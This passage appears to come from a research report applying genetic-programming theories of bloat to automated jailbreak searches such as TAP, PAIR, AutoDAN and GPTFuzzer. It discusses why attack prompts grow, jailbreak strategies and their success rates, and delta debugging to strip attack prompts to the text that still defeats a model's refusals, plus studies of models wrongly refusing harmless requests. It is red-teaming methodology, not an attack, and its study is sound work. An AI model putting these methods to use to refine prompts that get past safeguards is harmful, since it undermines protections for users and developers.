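If the theory is right, removing a larger branch should do more damage, while the size of the inserted branch should matter less. Soule and Heckendorn found that fitness did fall more when crossover removed a larger branch, and that the size of the inserted branch was much more weakly correlated with the loss of fitness.

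In one typical run among Langdon's long runs, 6,695 children were less fit than their parents although both parents had the top score. About 51% of these children were smaller than their first parent, the one that supplied the root, and 30% were larger, so damaging crossovers did tend to remove more than they added. But 90% of the first parents were already smaller than the population average, and on average that gap was much bigger than the change in size from the crossover. The unfit children in this run were therefore small mainly because small trees were easier to damage, which suggests that protection was a stronger influence than removal bias.

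### The nature of the search space

Langdon and Poli's own explanation for their results on the ant trail starts from the number of possible programs at each size. It requires neither protection nor any special position for inactive code. With the multiplexer's four logical operations and six inputs, there are 144 possible trees of three nodes, 6,912 of five and 414,720 of seven, and the number keeps growing exponentially with size.

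Above a certain size, the share of programs that compute any given function is roughly constant. Poli and colleagues illustrate this with trees built from three inputs and a single logical operation, NAND. Such trees can compute 256 functions, and the proportion that computes each one levels off as the trees get larger. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with size, so if a constant share of them solves the problem, nearly all the solutions are long.

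A search usually reaches a point where it rarely finds better programs. Selection then rejects worse programs and accepts equally good ones, so the search wanders among programs of equal fitness. Most of these are long, so it tends to find longer ones. On this account, bloat should appear in any search that uses a fixed fitness measure and candidates of variable length, unless its operators favour short candidates.

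Langdon (1998) tested the prediction by solving the ant trail with a population and with methods that don't use one: simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse program, and two kinds of hill climbing. He used two versions of a mutation operator. The version he calls unbiased produced bloat, as the theory predicts. The length-neutral version produced none in annealing or hill climbing, but programs still grew when a population competed. Langdon concluded that bloat had two causes. Operators with no length bias tend to sample larger trees because there are more of them, and, as the protection theory holds, competition within a population favours longer programs because they usually reproduce more accurately.

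In 1999, Langdon and colleagues attributed bloat under common operators primarily to the exponential shape of the search space. They built operators that produced considerably less bloat, which makes their explanation more convincing than counting programs alone would.

The shape of the space can also be used to predict how fast programs grow. Langdon's tutorial reports that subtree crossover deepens trees by roughly one level per generation, ranging from 0.5 to 2.2 across problems and runs. Most binary trees with $n$ internal nodes have a depth near $2\sqrt{\pi n}$, so a tree that is twice as deep typically has four times as many nodes. If depth grows steadily, size should eventually grow with the square of the number of generations.

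Langdon (2000), in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, tested this prediction for up to 600 generations. On a curve-fitting problem, the average exponent rose from about 1.0 to 1.9, close to the predicted 2. On the multiplexer it rose only from 1.25 to 1.5. Multiplexer scores are whole numbers up to 64, so an entire population can tie, leaving selection no basis for favouring one program over another. In curve fitting, small differences in error remain possible, so selection continues. The result fits the idea that programs drift towards the most common tree shapes, but that argument takes the observed steady increase in depth as given.

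### Crossover bias

Crossover changes the distribution of program sizes but not the mean. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, ran crossover without selection on populations of 100,000 programs for 500 generations. In one run, every program began as a binary tree of 31 nodes. The mean drifted only slightly, to 27.3 nodes, but the population came to contain many tiny programs and a long tail of large ones.

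For binary trees, the predicted proportion with $n$ internal nodes is

$$\Pr\{n\} = (1-2p)\binom{2n+1}{n}(1-p)^{n+1}p^{n},$$

where the mean size fixes the constant $p$. A mean of 27.3 gives $p \approx 0.397$. According to the formula, 12.5% of programs then have a single node, 9.0% have three and 7.1% have five. More than a quarter of the population therefore has five nodes or fewer, although nothing at the start had fewer than 31. Poli and colleagues could not prove the formula for the general case, but it matched their simulations closely.

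Dignum and Poli built the crossover bias theory on this result in 2007. Programs of one or three nodes can't solve most problems of practical interest, so selection discards them. The remaining programs are larger than average, so the mean size rises. Crossover then redistributes sizes around the new mean, producing more tiny programs that selection discards, and the cycle repeats.

A very short, unfit candidate can account for much of the increase in mean size. In the earlier example, selection raises the mean size of the four candidates by 15.6 units. If the short candidate is left out, the other three have a mean size of 150, and selection raises it by only 3.6 units.

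Poli, McPhee and Vanneschi (2008), in *The impact of population size on code growth in GP*, identified two weaknesses in the theory. It assumed a population large enough to contain programs of every relevant size, and it did not define what it means for short programs to be unfit. In their revised version, bloat occurs only if short programs are less fit than long ones in a sample weighted towards fitter programs, since those are the ones a search visits. The revised theory also predicts that smaller populations bloat more slowly. Experiments on two standard problems confirmed both predictions.

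This theory is the easiest of the four to test, because it requires an observable surplus of very short, unfit candidates. It is also the narrowest, because it depends on how subtree crossover changes the distribution of sizes.

### Is there a limit to bloat?

Langdon's 2017 experiment partly tested whether growth ever stops. In the populations of 500, it continued long after every program had the top score. Crossover still damaged a child now and then, and the damaged children tended to be small. With tournaments of seven, one unfit program affects about 14 of the 1,000 parent selections for the next generation. That was enough to keep the trees growing over thousands of generations, and the first run ended in generation 5,355 when a tree hit the limit of a million nodes.

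Growth was not continuous. In about a third of the generations after 312, every program had the top score, so selection had no effect and the mean size could rise or fall. Langdon compares this to the gambler's ruin, in which someone who keeps making fair bets with limited money eventually goes broke. Trees can't shrink below one node, and a population of tiny trees is hard to enlarge by crossover. But before the trees got that small, some would lose fitness, and selection would favour the larger ones again.

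From this, Langdon estimated where growth should stall. If a tree has $S$ nodes and a core of $C$ effective ones, a random cut hits the core with probability $C/S$. In a population of $N$, crossover therefore hits the core about $NC/S$ times per generation. Once that number falls below one, the selection that drives growth largely disappears, which happens near

$$S \approx N \times C.$$

The effective code averaged 497 nodes, so the estimate for a population of 500 was 248,500 nodes.

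Langdon tested the idea without a size limit by running ten populations of 50 programs for up to 100,000 generations. He expected a limit of about 25,000 nodes. The largest tree in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but by the end of the run the average tree was 0.01% to 6% of that size. The median of the mean tree size across all runs and generations was 42,507 nodes, less than twice the estimate.

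The evidence suggests that program size fluctuates around a certain level, sometimes rising far above it. But this evidence comes from a single logic problem on which every program in a population can get the same score, and only two of the ten small populations ever reached the top score. Growth might not stall in the same way if fitness varied continuously. Even if the estimate held generally, a limit of 500 times the useful code would be far too high to replace deliberate control of length.

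### Where the theories conflict

All four theories are compatible with the size evolution equation, since each gives a reason why larger programs should be selected more often. The causes they propose can also operate together. Their supporters disagree mainly about which matters most, and some of the evidence conflicts.

The clearest dispute is over whether the search space causes programs to grow. Langdon and colleagues called it the primary cause in 1999. Soule and Heckendorn, who called this explanation drift, thought their results seemed to refute it. They argued that a general tendency to wander towards larger programs would not explain why removing a branch mattered so much more than adding one.

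A 2002 simulation by Banzhaf and Langdon supports a compromise between the protection theory and the search-space theory. As Poli and colleagues describe it, the model has no program structure and represents each individual only by a fitness value, an amount of active code and an amount of inactive code. It draws fitness from a bell curve, and its mutation operator favours neither growth nor shrinkage. Even so, it reproduced effects very similar to those in real runs, including some predicted by each theory. The model shows that bloat can occur without trees or crossover, but it leaves out too much to establish how much each cause contributes in a real system.

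The work on crossover bias raises a different problem for the search-space theory, which assumes that the search samples programs without regard to length. Subtree crossover doesn't sample this way. In the binary-tree example from 2006, crossover without selection would produce the same one-node program once every 16 crossovers on average, and any particular long program hardly ever. There may be vastly more long solutions, but crossover alone is not equally likely to find each of them. The search-space theory therefore seems to fit mutation that samples freely better than it fits standard crossover.

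Crossover bias has the opposite limitation, since it can't explain why programs grew in the ant-trail runs that used mutation. It also describes the distribution of program sizes best when there is no selection. In Langdon's long runs, it predicted the location of the peak and the tails reasonably well, but groups of trees were more similar in size than the theory predicted. Langdon suggests that selection, though very weak, was still shaping the population.

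### Work since 2024

Recent work has not settled the dispute. Banzhaf and Bakurov's review from 2024 still presents search-space, crossover-bias and protection explanations side by side.

Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025) offer a new explanation of program growth in linear genetic programming, where a program is a list of instructions instead of a tree, in *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums*. They criticise an earlier mathematical account for assuming an infinitely large population, crossover as the only operator and just two possible fitness values. Their analysis uses a single operator that adds or removes a random instruction.

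Huang and colleagues measure how far a program is from a perfect one by the number of instructions that separate them. A perfect program stays perfect when a useless instruction is added, so there are many more versions of it at greater lengths. They argue that adding an instruction is therefore more likely than removing one to keep a program at the same distance or bring it closer. In 50 runs on each of their example problems, mean program size grew consistently even though the operator added and removed instructions with equal probability.

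The argument relies on approximations, including that the distribution of distances is nearly the same at every program size. But the experiment produced bloat without crossover, branches or any bias in the operator itself towards longer programs, so subtree crossover is not a necessary cause. The result is broadly consistent with the search-space theory.

One of their measurements fits the older theory less well. On four problems, the average error of randomly generated programs rose with size, whereas the theory holds that fitness stops varying with size above some threshold. The programs may have been below that threshold. A search can favour additions even when long programs are worse on average, because it starts from a good program and compares that program's children.

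Other theorists study the consequences of bloat rather than its causes. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) analyses programs that fit formulas to data and derives a limit on how much worse they can perform on new data than on the data used to evolve them. Part of that limit depends on how many tree structures the search can choose from. Bloat increases that number, which may make a program more likely to fit chance patterns in its training data.

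## Finding which cause is at work in a prompt search

The theories from genetic programming describe trees of code that exchange branches, but prompt searches have no trees, and many have no crossover. A language model does most of the rewriting, so prompts can grow even when selection doesn't favor the added text. To find the cause of growth in a particular search, a tester has to rule out the theories that cannot apply, then measure how much of the growth comes from rewriting and how much from selection.

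### Which theories can apply to prompts

Removal bias and crossover bias both depend on crossover, so neither can occur in TAP, where every prompt has one parent. Both could occur in AutoDAN, which swaps sentences between prompts. Removal bias would require unimportant sentences to be shorter than average, so that replacing one usually lengthens the prompt without lowering its score. Crossover bias would require the swaps to produce many very short prompts that fail, which would show up in a histogram of the new candidates' lengths. Neither theory fits an operator that merges two whole prompts, as in GPTFuzzer, because a merged prompt is usually longer than either parent and both theories assume that crossover leaves the mean size unchanged.

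Part of the crossover-bias theory also applies to searches without crossover. A rewriting model may sometimes return a fragment or reduce a prompt to the bare request. If such short failures are common, selection raises the mean length by discarding them.

The protection theory needs more adjustment. A prompt has no strictly inactive text, because the target processes every token and any of them can affect the answer. Some sentences may matter very little, but only an experiment can identify them. The theory also fits small edits better than wholesale rewriting, because an operator that replaces one random word will usually miss the important words in a long, padded prompt, while a model that rewrites the whole prompt can damage them however much padding surrounds them. A tester can check the theory by comparing parents that have the same score but different lengths. If the longer parents'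 children keep that score more often, padding may be protecting them.

The search-space theory starts from the fact that the number of possible candidates grows with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each extra token multiplies the number of possible texts by 50,000, but nearly all of those texts are gibberish that no rewriting model would produce. A weaker version of the theory could still hold if, among the rewrites the model does produce, the longer ones keep the parent's score more often than the shorter ones. *Why is prompting hard?* gives mixed evidence. In its experiments with binary sequences, many prompts were often nearly as good as the best one, so a search could move among them with little loss in score. In its tests on real language models, where the prompts had to make film reviews of a given sentiment more likely, the best prompts tended to be very short. Overcoming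 a trained refusal is a different task and may need more text.

### Splitting growth into selection and rewriting

The size evolution equation from Poli and colleagues has no term for rewriting, because symmetric crossover doesn't change the expected mean size. Price's full equation does have one. If $d_i$ is the average change in length when the operator rewrites candidate $i$, the expected change in mean length is

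$$E[\Delta\bar\ell] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\bar f} + \frac{\overline{f d}}{\bar f}.$$

The first term is the effect of selection, as before. The second is the average change from rewriting, weighted by how often each candidate is selected.

In the earlier example, selection raised the mean length of four candidates from 125 to 140.6 units. If each rewrite then adds 10%, the children have a mean length of 154.7 units. Of the total rise of 29.7 units, 15.6 come from selection and 14.1 from rewriting.

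The rewriting term differs slightly from operator bias. Without selection, the same rewrites would raise the mean by 12.5 units, from 125 to 137.5. They add 14.1 units in the real search because selection picks longer parents, and a 10% increase adds more to a longer text. A tester who subtracted 12.5 from the total would credit selection with 17.2 units instead of 15.6.

It is more accurate to compute both terms from the log, which takes three averages per generation:

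- the mean length of all candidates that could become parents
- the mean length of the actual parents, counting each one once for every child it has
- the mean length of the children

The difference between the first two is the effect of selection, and the difference between the last two is the effect of rewriting. A candidate that survives unchanged counts as its own child. For crossover, the parents' length is the average of the two parents' lengths. For example, when ToxSearch joined questions of 9 and 15 words, the child had 24 words and its parents averaged 12, so rewriting added 12 words. TAP rewrites before it selects, so the tester should compare the parents with all their variations, and then the variations with the survivors of each pruning step.

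The terms from one generation of a small population are weak evidence, but they can be summed over a whole run and compared across repeated runs. A large selection term is not evidence of bloat, because the extra text in the longer prompts may have made them more effective. In PAIR and TAP, the rewriting term includes any selection the attacker model does while writing.

### How language models change length when they rewrite

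Real models don't seem to lengthen text by a fixed 10% per rewrite, which would multiply length almost sevenfold in 20 generations. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had models rewrite texts repeatedly without selection, which comes close to measuring operator bias directly. Each chain began with a human-written text. A model rewrote it, a fresh copy of the same model rewrote the result, and so on for 50 steps. The experiment covered 20 starting texts, six models and three instructions: to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it.

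On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened the texts, while Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. For each model and instruction, Perez and colleagues fitted a line predicting a text's final length from its initial length. Every line implied that length would eventually settle at a particular value. Looser instructions generally pulled the texts more strongly towards these values, though the pull was weaker for length than for toxicity.

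Single rewrites can also lengthen short texts and shorten longer ones. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked several models to improve argumentative texts. Student essays shrank by between 4.66% and 37.39% on average, while the texts in a collection of very short arguments grew by about 40%. A tester who measured operator bias only on one-line seeds could therefore conclude that a model always adds text, even if the same model would shorten a 600-token template.

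The forecast is very different if the rewriting model moves texts towards a preferred length. If it moves every text halfway towards 160 units, rewriting adds 9.7 units on average in the four-candidate example, where the selected parents average 140.6. Once the parents average more than 160, rewriting lowers the average. Even if selection kept adding 15.6 units in every generation, the mean would settle at about 176. A prompt population that grows quickly and then levels off may have reached the model's preferred length, plus a small contribution from selection.

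None of these texts were adversarial prompts, and the models are now old, so the specific lengths won't carry over. Testers have to measure the model and instruction they are using.

### Runs that isolate one cause

To measure operator bias, the tester can repeat the search with parents picked at random, as Langdon and Poli did for evolved programs. Because this search ignores scores, it doesn't need to query the target unless its operators read the target's answers. If the rewriting model normally sees scores, the tester should give it shuffled ones. Any consistent change in mean length then comes from the operators.

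A run without selection should be short, because the prompts lose their content as their length changes. In the chains from Perez and colleagues, toxicity fell to nearly zero very quickly. After several rounds, an adversarial prompt may have turned into an ordinary request, which the model may lengthen or shorten differently. It also helps to save prompts from several generations of the real search and have the model rewrite each one many times. This gives the average change in length for prompts of the kind and length that the search handles.

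The opposite test removes operator bias and leaves selection in place. Telling the model that rewrites the prompts to keep their length the same may be enough. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), a model rewrote 80 passages of 47 to 262 words and was told to stay within 15% of the original length. The median rewrite was 99.1% as long as the original, although 16 of the 80 fell outside the range. If prompts still grow under such an instruction, selection is probably responsible. The tester should still measure the average change in length per rewrite, because a mean loss of 0.9% would shorten prompts by about 17% over 20 generations and could hide some of the growth from selection.

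It also helps to compare operators that add, replace and delete text. For each one, the tester records the average change in length and the share of children that score at least as well as their parents. Suppose an operator adds or removes ten tokens with equal probability, and 70% of the additions but only 40% of the deletions keep the score. Among the children that the search accepts, the average change is

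$$\frac{0.7 - 0.4}{0.7 + 0.4} \times 10 \approx 2.7 \text{ tokens}.$$

The weaker search-space argument predicts that prompts will grow even when the operator has no length bias, but such growth could also mean that the deletions removed useful text. Replacements of equal length can test the protection theory, as Soule and Heckendorn's single-node mutations did for programs. If adding more of these replacements makes prompts grow faster, the extra length is probably a response to damage.

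### Lucky candidates

Because a search usually tests each candidate only a few times, some candidates survive by luck. Suppose a model adds ten useless tokens to a cooking prompt, and both versions make the assistant measure in cups half the time. If the search tries each version on four questions and keeps the longer one only when it succeeds more often, it will keep 36% of such additions.

Larger samples don't solve this by themselves. With 100 questions each, ties become rare, but the search still keeps 47% of the useless additions. Requiring the child to win by at least ten percentage points at that sample size would cut the share to about 9%.

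Chance makes prompts grow when most rewrites add text, because the search then keeps useless additions that scored well by luck. If rewrites removed useless text as often as they added it, the lucky additions and removals would cancel out. Chance could also favour long prompts if their scores varied more than those of short prompts, since a candidate with more variable scores is more likely to get an exceptionally high one.

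Luck can cause more growth in some searches than in others, depending on whether the search keeps old scores. If it does, a prompt that scored well by luck is hard for the next candidate to beat. Among 100 equally good candidates tried in turn, about four would be expected to set a new record, assuming no ties. If the search instead retests the parent alongside each child, the parent loses its lucky score, and nearly half of the useless additions can pass. The drawback of keeping old scores is that a lucky prompt can stay at the top indefinitely.

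Re-scoring every candidate reliably takes a lot of data. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, analyse a search for ordinary task prompts that keeps four candidates and makes three rewrites of each. They calculate that re-scoring would need at least 145 fresh examples per candidate in each round to keep the risk of losing more than 20 points of true quality to at most 5%. They chose to keep old scores instead, and point out that the winner's recorded score is too high on average because it is the maximum of many. Finding the single best prompt can take even more data, and in the film-review tests it took about 1,700 reviews to identify it half the time. Grießhaber, Kimmich and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolbox for Improving Evolutionary Prompt Search*, stop scoring a child prompt early if it isn't beating its parents. This saves queries, but each decision then rests on fewer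 answers.

A tester can estimate the effect of luck after the search by scoring the saved candidates again on fresh samples. If $f'$ is the new score, the selection term splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\bar f} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f')}{\bar f} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f-f')}{\bar f}.$$

In the four-candidate example, the original scores were 2, 4, 5 and 5. Suppose the longest candidate scores only 4 the second time and the others don't change. The first part is then 10.9 units and the second is 4.7, so luck accounts for about 30% of the growth from selection. In practice, each new score should be an average over many answers, because noise in the new scores makes the split less accurate. Scoring fresh answers also doesn't remove a judge's consistent bias toward certain kinds of text, because the same bias affects the new scores.

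The most direct test is to rerun the whole search, rescoring parents and children before every selection. If the prompts grow more slowly while their true success rate stays the same, lucky scores were one cause of the growth.

### GEPA and ESPO: growth in ordinary task prompts

The best measurements come from searches that improve prompts for ordinary tasks, such as answering questions or classifying tweets. One widely used search is GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It runs a prompt on a few training examples, then has a language model revise the prompt using the answers and feedback. *AdaGEPA* (2026) explains that GEPA tests the original prompt (the parent) and the revision (the child) on the same small batch, and a child that passes gets a full evaluation on a validation set. The search returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. Luck can affect both the batch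 test and the final choice.

GEPA's operator also seems likely to lengthen prompts. It instructs the rewriting model to include all niche and domain-specific facts it can identify, along with any generally useful strategy, and has no instruction to delete anything. GEPA rarely uses crossover, which only combines separate prompts for different parts of a system. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) adds a line to GEPA's instruction to the effect that shorter is better, all else being equal. Running both versions with random selection would measure how much that line changes the operator bias, and would take little compute.

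Prompt growth is common in these searches. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's final prompts were about twice as long as the initial ones. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) tests a different optimiser and plots prompt length and score at every iteration, which nobody seems to have done for adversarial prompts. On questions that require several documents, the largest gain in score came early, and the score then stayed fairly stable while the prompt kept growing. A task on formulas showed much the same pattern. Bloat should produce this pattern, although three tasks are a small sample.

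In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind AutoDAN) tried to find the causes. They ran GEPA and their own system, ESPO, on seven tasks, each with 70 training, 30 validation and 500 test examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered the questions and rewrote the prompts. Every search started from a deliberately weak prompt, such as one that told the model to refuse to answer.

They blame GEPA's growth on three weaknesses:

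- GEPA sees only a few errors at a time, so it adds a rule for each symptom without finding the common cause. By their estimate, it could need about 15 rounds to see every type of error.
- It has a single mutation operator. When that operator can't fix an error, it adds more rules.
- It chooses among about ten candidates using only 30 validation examples, so a long prompt can win by chance.

As an example of the third weakness, if ten prompts all had a true accuracy of 75% and each was tested on its own 30 examples, the highest score would average about 87%. Testing them all on the same 30 examples reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

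ESPO has a remedy for each cause. Before rewriting, it sorts all the training errors into three to seven patterns. It then uses four rewriting strategies: fixing the causes of errors, merging rules without lengthening the prompt, softening or removing rules that apply too often, and adding facts. Finally, it draws 20 random resamples of the validation examples and picks the prompt that ranks first most often. Liu and colleagues also added each remedy to GEPA separately, and tested a version of GEPA with a request for compact prompts and a length limit.

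| Version | Mean accuracy | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak starting prompt | 31.1% | 214 |
| GEPA | 70.9% | 1,878 |
| GEPA with all errors sorted | 73.2% | 1,843 |
| GEPA with four strategies | 72.4% | 1,924 |
| GEPA with resampling | 72.5% | 1,816 |
| GEPA with length control | 71.0% | 1,171 |
| ESPO | 74.7% | 1,004 |

GEPA added 1,664 characters to the average starting prompt and gained almost 40 points of accuracy, so much of the growth was useful. But ESPO gained more with 790 added characters, so GEPA's prompts were longer than they needed to be. The best estimate of the excess is about 700 characters, because GEPA with length control produced prompts that much shorter and just as accurate on average. The excess varied by task. On grade-school maths problems, GEPA and ESPO both ended with 660 characters and 96.8% accuracy, while on the multi-document questions GEPA used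 2,845 characters to reach about the same accuracy as ESPO did with 1,008. Length control also lowered GEPA's accuracy by 4.2 points on those questions, so some of the text it removed was probably useful.

Liu and colleagues conclude that all three remedies are necessary, because none shortened the prompts by as much as 4% on its own. The experiment doesn't establish this, because ESPO also breaks ties in favour of shorter prompts, both when it trims the population and when it picks the winner. Ties are likely to be common with only 30 validation examples. One of ESPO's four strategies also forbids longer prompts. That strategy can't be the whole explanation, since GEPA with all four strategies produced the longest prompts in the table, but it may matter once selection prefers short candidates. A run of ESPO without the preference for shorter prompts would help settle the question.

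The evidence on luck is also incomplete. On the tweet task, increasing the number of resamples from 1 to 20 changed the winning prompt from one with 1,214 characters to one with 774, with almost the same test accuracy. The choice of winner can therefore greatly affect length. But every resample reuses the same 30 examples, so resampling can't correct for an unrepresentative set.

Acharya and colleagues, also at Amazon, give a simpler explanation, which is that prompts keep growing because the rewriting model mostly adds text. They built a length penalty into their search but switched it off in every experiment they report, and they don't measure operator bias. In terms of Price's equation, they place the cause in the rewriting term. Liu and colleagues place two of their three causes there and the third, noisy selection, in the selection term. Splitting the growth in GEPA's logs into these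 two terms would show how much each contributes.

These results probably apply better to some adversarial searches than to others. A task prompt has to handle many different examples, so every new error is a reason to add a rule. A GPTFuzzer template has to work on many questions and could accumulate text in the same way. A PAIR or TAP prompt targets a single request, so if it keeps growing, a more likely cause is the length the rewriting model tends to produce.

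## Testing whether the added text contributes to success

To find out whether the added text helps an attack succeed, a tester has to change the text and see whether the success rate changes. Knowing why prompts grew isn't enough, because a rewriting model that lengthens everything may still add a sentence the attack needs, and selection can favour long prompts whose extra text does nothing. Much of the published evidence on length comes from comparing prompts that also differ in other ways, rather than from such tests.

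### Why a correlation proves little

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined 448 jailbreak prompts from forums and other websites with 161 forbidden questions. (They are not the group behind GPTFuzzer.) They drew five answers for each combination they tested, and human annotators rated every answer from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed response. A prompt's harm score is its highest rating for each question, averaged over the questions. On ChatGPT, prompt length in tokens had a correlation of 0.218 with the harm score and 0.207 with the success rate (the share of answers that were not refusals).

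Yu and colleagues concluded that longer and more complex prompts could help an attack, but length accounts for less than 5% of the variation in harm scores. The correlation is also hard to interpret because the prompts use different strategies, and some strategies need more words than others. The scores below are averages over three target models.

| Strategy | Prompts | Mean tokens | Harm score (0–3) | Success rate |
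|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised intent | 10 | 47 | 0.71 | 21% |
| Structured response | 42 | 156 | 0.70 | 20% |
| Role play | 141 | 305 | 0.83 | 24% |
| Several strategies combined | 37 | 397 | 0.95 | 29% |
| Simulated AI model | 218 | 434 | 0.91 | 27% |

The two strategies with the shortest prompts also have the lowest scores, so differences between strategies could explain part of the correlation between length and success. They probably don't explain all of it, because the average scores differ only slightly. Yu and colleagues released their data, so anyone could check whether length still correlates with success within each strategy.

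The seed can mislead in the same way when the results combine runs from long templates that already worked with runs from bare requests.

Prompts can also grow longer because they succeed, since a search rewrites the prompts that score well and drops the rest. Suppose each rewrite of a cooking prompt adds ten useless tokens, and one rewrite in five also improves the wording. After 20 generations, the surviving prompts are 200 tokens longer and much more effective than their seeds, but deleting those 200 tokens would not change how well they work. People who write prompts by hand may produce the same pattern, since they have more reason to keep revising a prompt that works. The collection from Yu and colleagues contains many versions of the best-known prompts and leaves out those that forum users voted down.

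Early stopping can bias the correlation in the opposite direction, because the searches that fail run longest.

Comparing children of the same parent, written in the same generation for the same request, removes most of these differences. The longer child also differs in content, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of what the extra words mean.

### Studies that changed the text

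Mura and colleagues came closer to an experiment by setting the length themselves. They placed a prefix before each of 50 harmful requests and optimised its tokens by random search, with Mistral-7B as the target. With the number of search steps held constant, a larger share of requests succeeded as the prefix got longer. Neither strategy nor seed explains that result. But the search optimised every prefix, and a longer prefix gave it more tokens to adjust. The experiment therefore shows that more room for optimised text helped against one model, but not that length itself helps. Unoptimised prefixes of the same lengths would have been a useful comparison.

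The typical gain from adding text by hand appears to be zero. *Non-Monotonicity and Catastrophic Risk of Prompt Interventions in Adversarial LLM Control*, from an ICLR 2026 workshop, analyses a contest in which 247 participants played 29,084 matches with prompts for attacking or defending a model. Participants lengthened a prompt more than 1,000 times, and the median change in score was zero. Between 11% and 17% of these expansions led to a severe collapse in score, and the worst lowered it by more than half of the potential score. For attack prompts, very large additions did much more damage than moderate ones.

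This before-and-after comparison avoids the problem of different authors using different strategies. However, the participants chose what text to add and when, and they may have added it mostly when a prompt was already losing. Some additions could also have helped a great deal even though the median was zero. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that longer attack prompts work better.

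Yu and colleagues found that some of the text in one long prompt, the most effective in their collection, was necessary and some was not. They changed one component at a time and had people rate the answers again. Removing either of two components cut the success rate by almost half. Replacing them with shorter wording preserved more of the effect, and changing one character's name made little difference.

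Removing one part at a time can be misleading when parts are redundant, though. Suppose a cooking prompt contains both "My kitchen scales are broken" and "I have no way to weigh anything", and either sentence is enough to make the assistant use cups. Removing just one changes nothing, so each looks useless, but removing both would destroy the effect. To find out how much text can go, a tester has to keep each cut that preserves the effect and continue from the shorter version.

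### Delta debugging

Delta debugging does this systematically. Programmers first used it to shrink bug reports for the Mozilla browser, where a long web page would cause a crash and nobody knew which part was responsible. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, apply the standard algorithm, by Zeller and Hildebrandt, to prompts. It starts from a text that produces some effect and proceeds as follows:

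1. Divide the text into two parts.
2. Test each part alone. If one still produces the effect, keep only that part and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, leave out one part at a time and test the rest. If the effect survives, keep the shorter text, reduce the number of parts by one (but never below two), divide the text again and return to step 2.
4. If no cut preserves the effect, double the number of parts and return to step 2. Stop when every part is a single unit, such as a word, and no unit can go.

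The result is a minimal form, meaning that removing any one remaining unit destroys the effect. It may not be the shortest possible version, because a different order of cuts could lead to a shorter one, and removing two units together might preserve the effect even when removing either alone does not.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, use the method on harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. One of their examples is "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", an ordinary question about stopping a program. Their version of the algorithm skips step 2. It cuts whole sentences first and moves on to words once a single sentence is left. If the model refuses every fragment that contains "kill", the search runs like this:

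| Test | Text sent to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | python process running in the background? | answers |
| 2 | How do I kill a | refuses |
| 3 | I kill a | refuses |
| 4 | kill a | refuses |
| 5 | a | answers |
| 6 | kill | refuses |

Six tests reduce 11 words to one. When Zhou and colleagues replaced "kill" with "terminate" in the original question, the model answered it.

That last step is important because a minimal fragment is enough to produce the effect but may not be its only cause. Zhou and colleagues repeated the replacement on two sets of wrongly refused requests, using six models. Rewording only the minimal fragment ended 86% of the refusals in the set whose requests averaged about eight words, but only 52% in the set that averaged about 18. They attributed the lower figure to other triggers in the longer requests. Long adversarial prompts are likely to contain even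 more redundancy of this kind, so delta debugging may remove text that could also have produced the effect.

### Applying it to adversarial prompts

The tester should keep the request in an adversarial prompt fixed and let the algorithm cut only the text around it, whereas any word can be removed from a refused question. If the algorithm could cut the question about flour, it might reduce a cooking prompt to "cups", and an assistant that replies by explaining what a cup is has not broken its rule about recipes. It is best to start by deleting whole sentences, since deleting single words soon produces broken prose, and the target may react differently to that.

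Researchers can use the log described earlier to sort the deleted text by origin. Suppose a 600-token prompt consists of a 550-token seed and 50 tokens that the search added, and its minimal form keeps 190 tokens of the seed and 10 of the additions. Two thirds of the prompt, or 400 tokens, was unnecessary, but only the 40 deleted tokens that the search added are candidates for bloat. The other 360 came from the seed. If the search also reworded the seed, this division is approximate.

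How much of a prompt can be removed depends on the target model. Alfageeh and colleagues minimised the same 1,749-character worked example for six language models, each at two randomness settings, and required the model to keep giving the same output on two test inputs. They could remove 65.3% of the characters on average, ranging from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. A sentence that looks like padding on one model may therefore be necessary on another. When a search optimises prompts against several targets, the tester should reduce them against all of those targets before calling any text useless.

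The number of queries is manageable for short texts. Zhou and colleagues needed about 11 queries per request in the shorter set and 18 in the longer one. The number grows when little of the text can be removed. If a prompt has 32 sentences and needs them all, their procedure tests 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 shortened versions, or 62 in total. That is practical for a few dozen prompts, but probably not for an archive of 10,000.

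Little seems removable from the prompts of GCG, the older gradient-based attack. Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) found in *Mask-GCG* that most tokens in GCG's suffixes mattered, but that a minority, averaging 7.5% of a 30-token suffix, could be removed without a significant loss of success.

### Repeating each test

A shortened prompt can succeed or fail by chance, just as a candidate can survive a search by chance, so testing each shortened prompt once is not enough. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the target's sampling to its least random level. Alfageeh and colleagues reran every apparent success and marked it as unresolved if the result didn't recur.

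A more general solution is to send each version ten times and keep the cut only if the effect appears at least six times. The chance of keeping it then depends on the true success rate of the shortened prompt, here the share of answers that show the effect:

| True success rate after the cut | Chance of keeping the cut |
|---|---|
| 80% | 97% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 20% | 0.6% |

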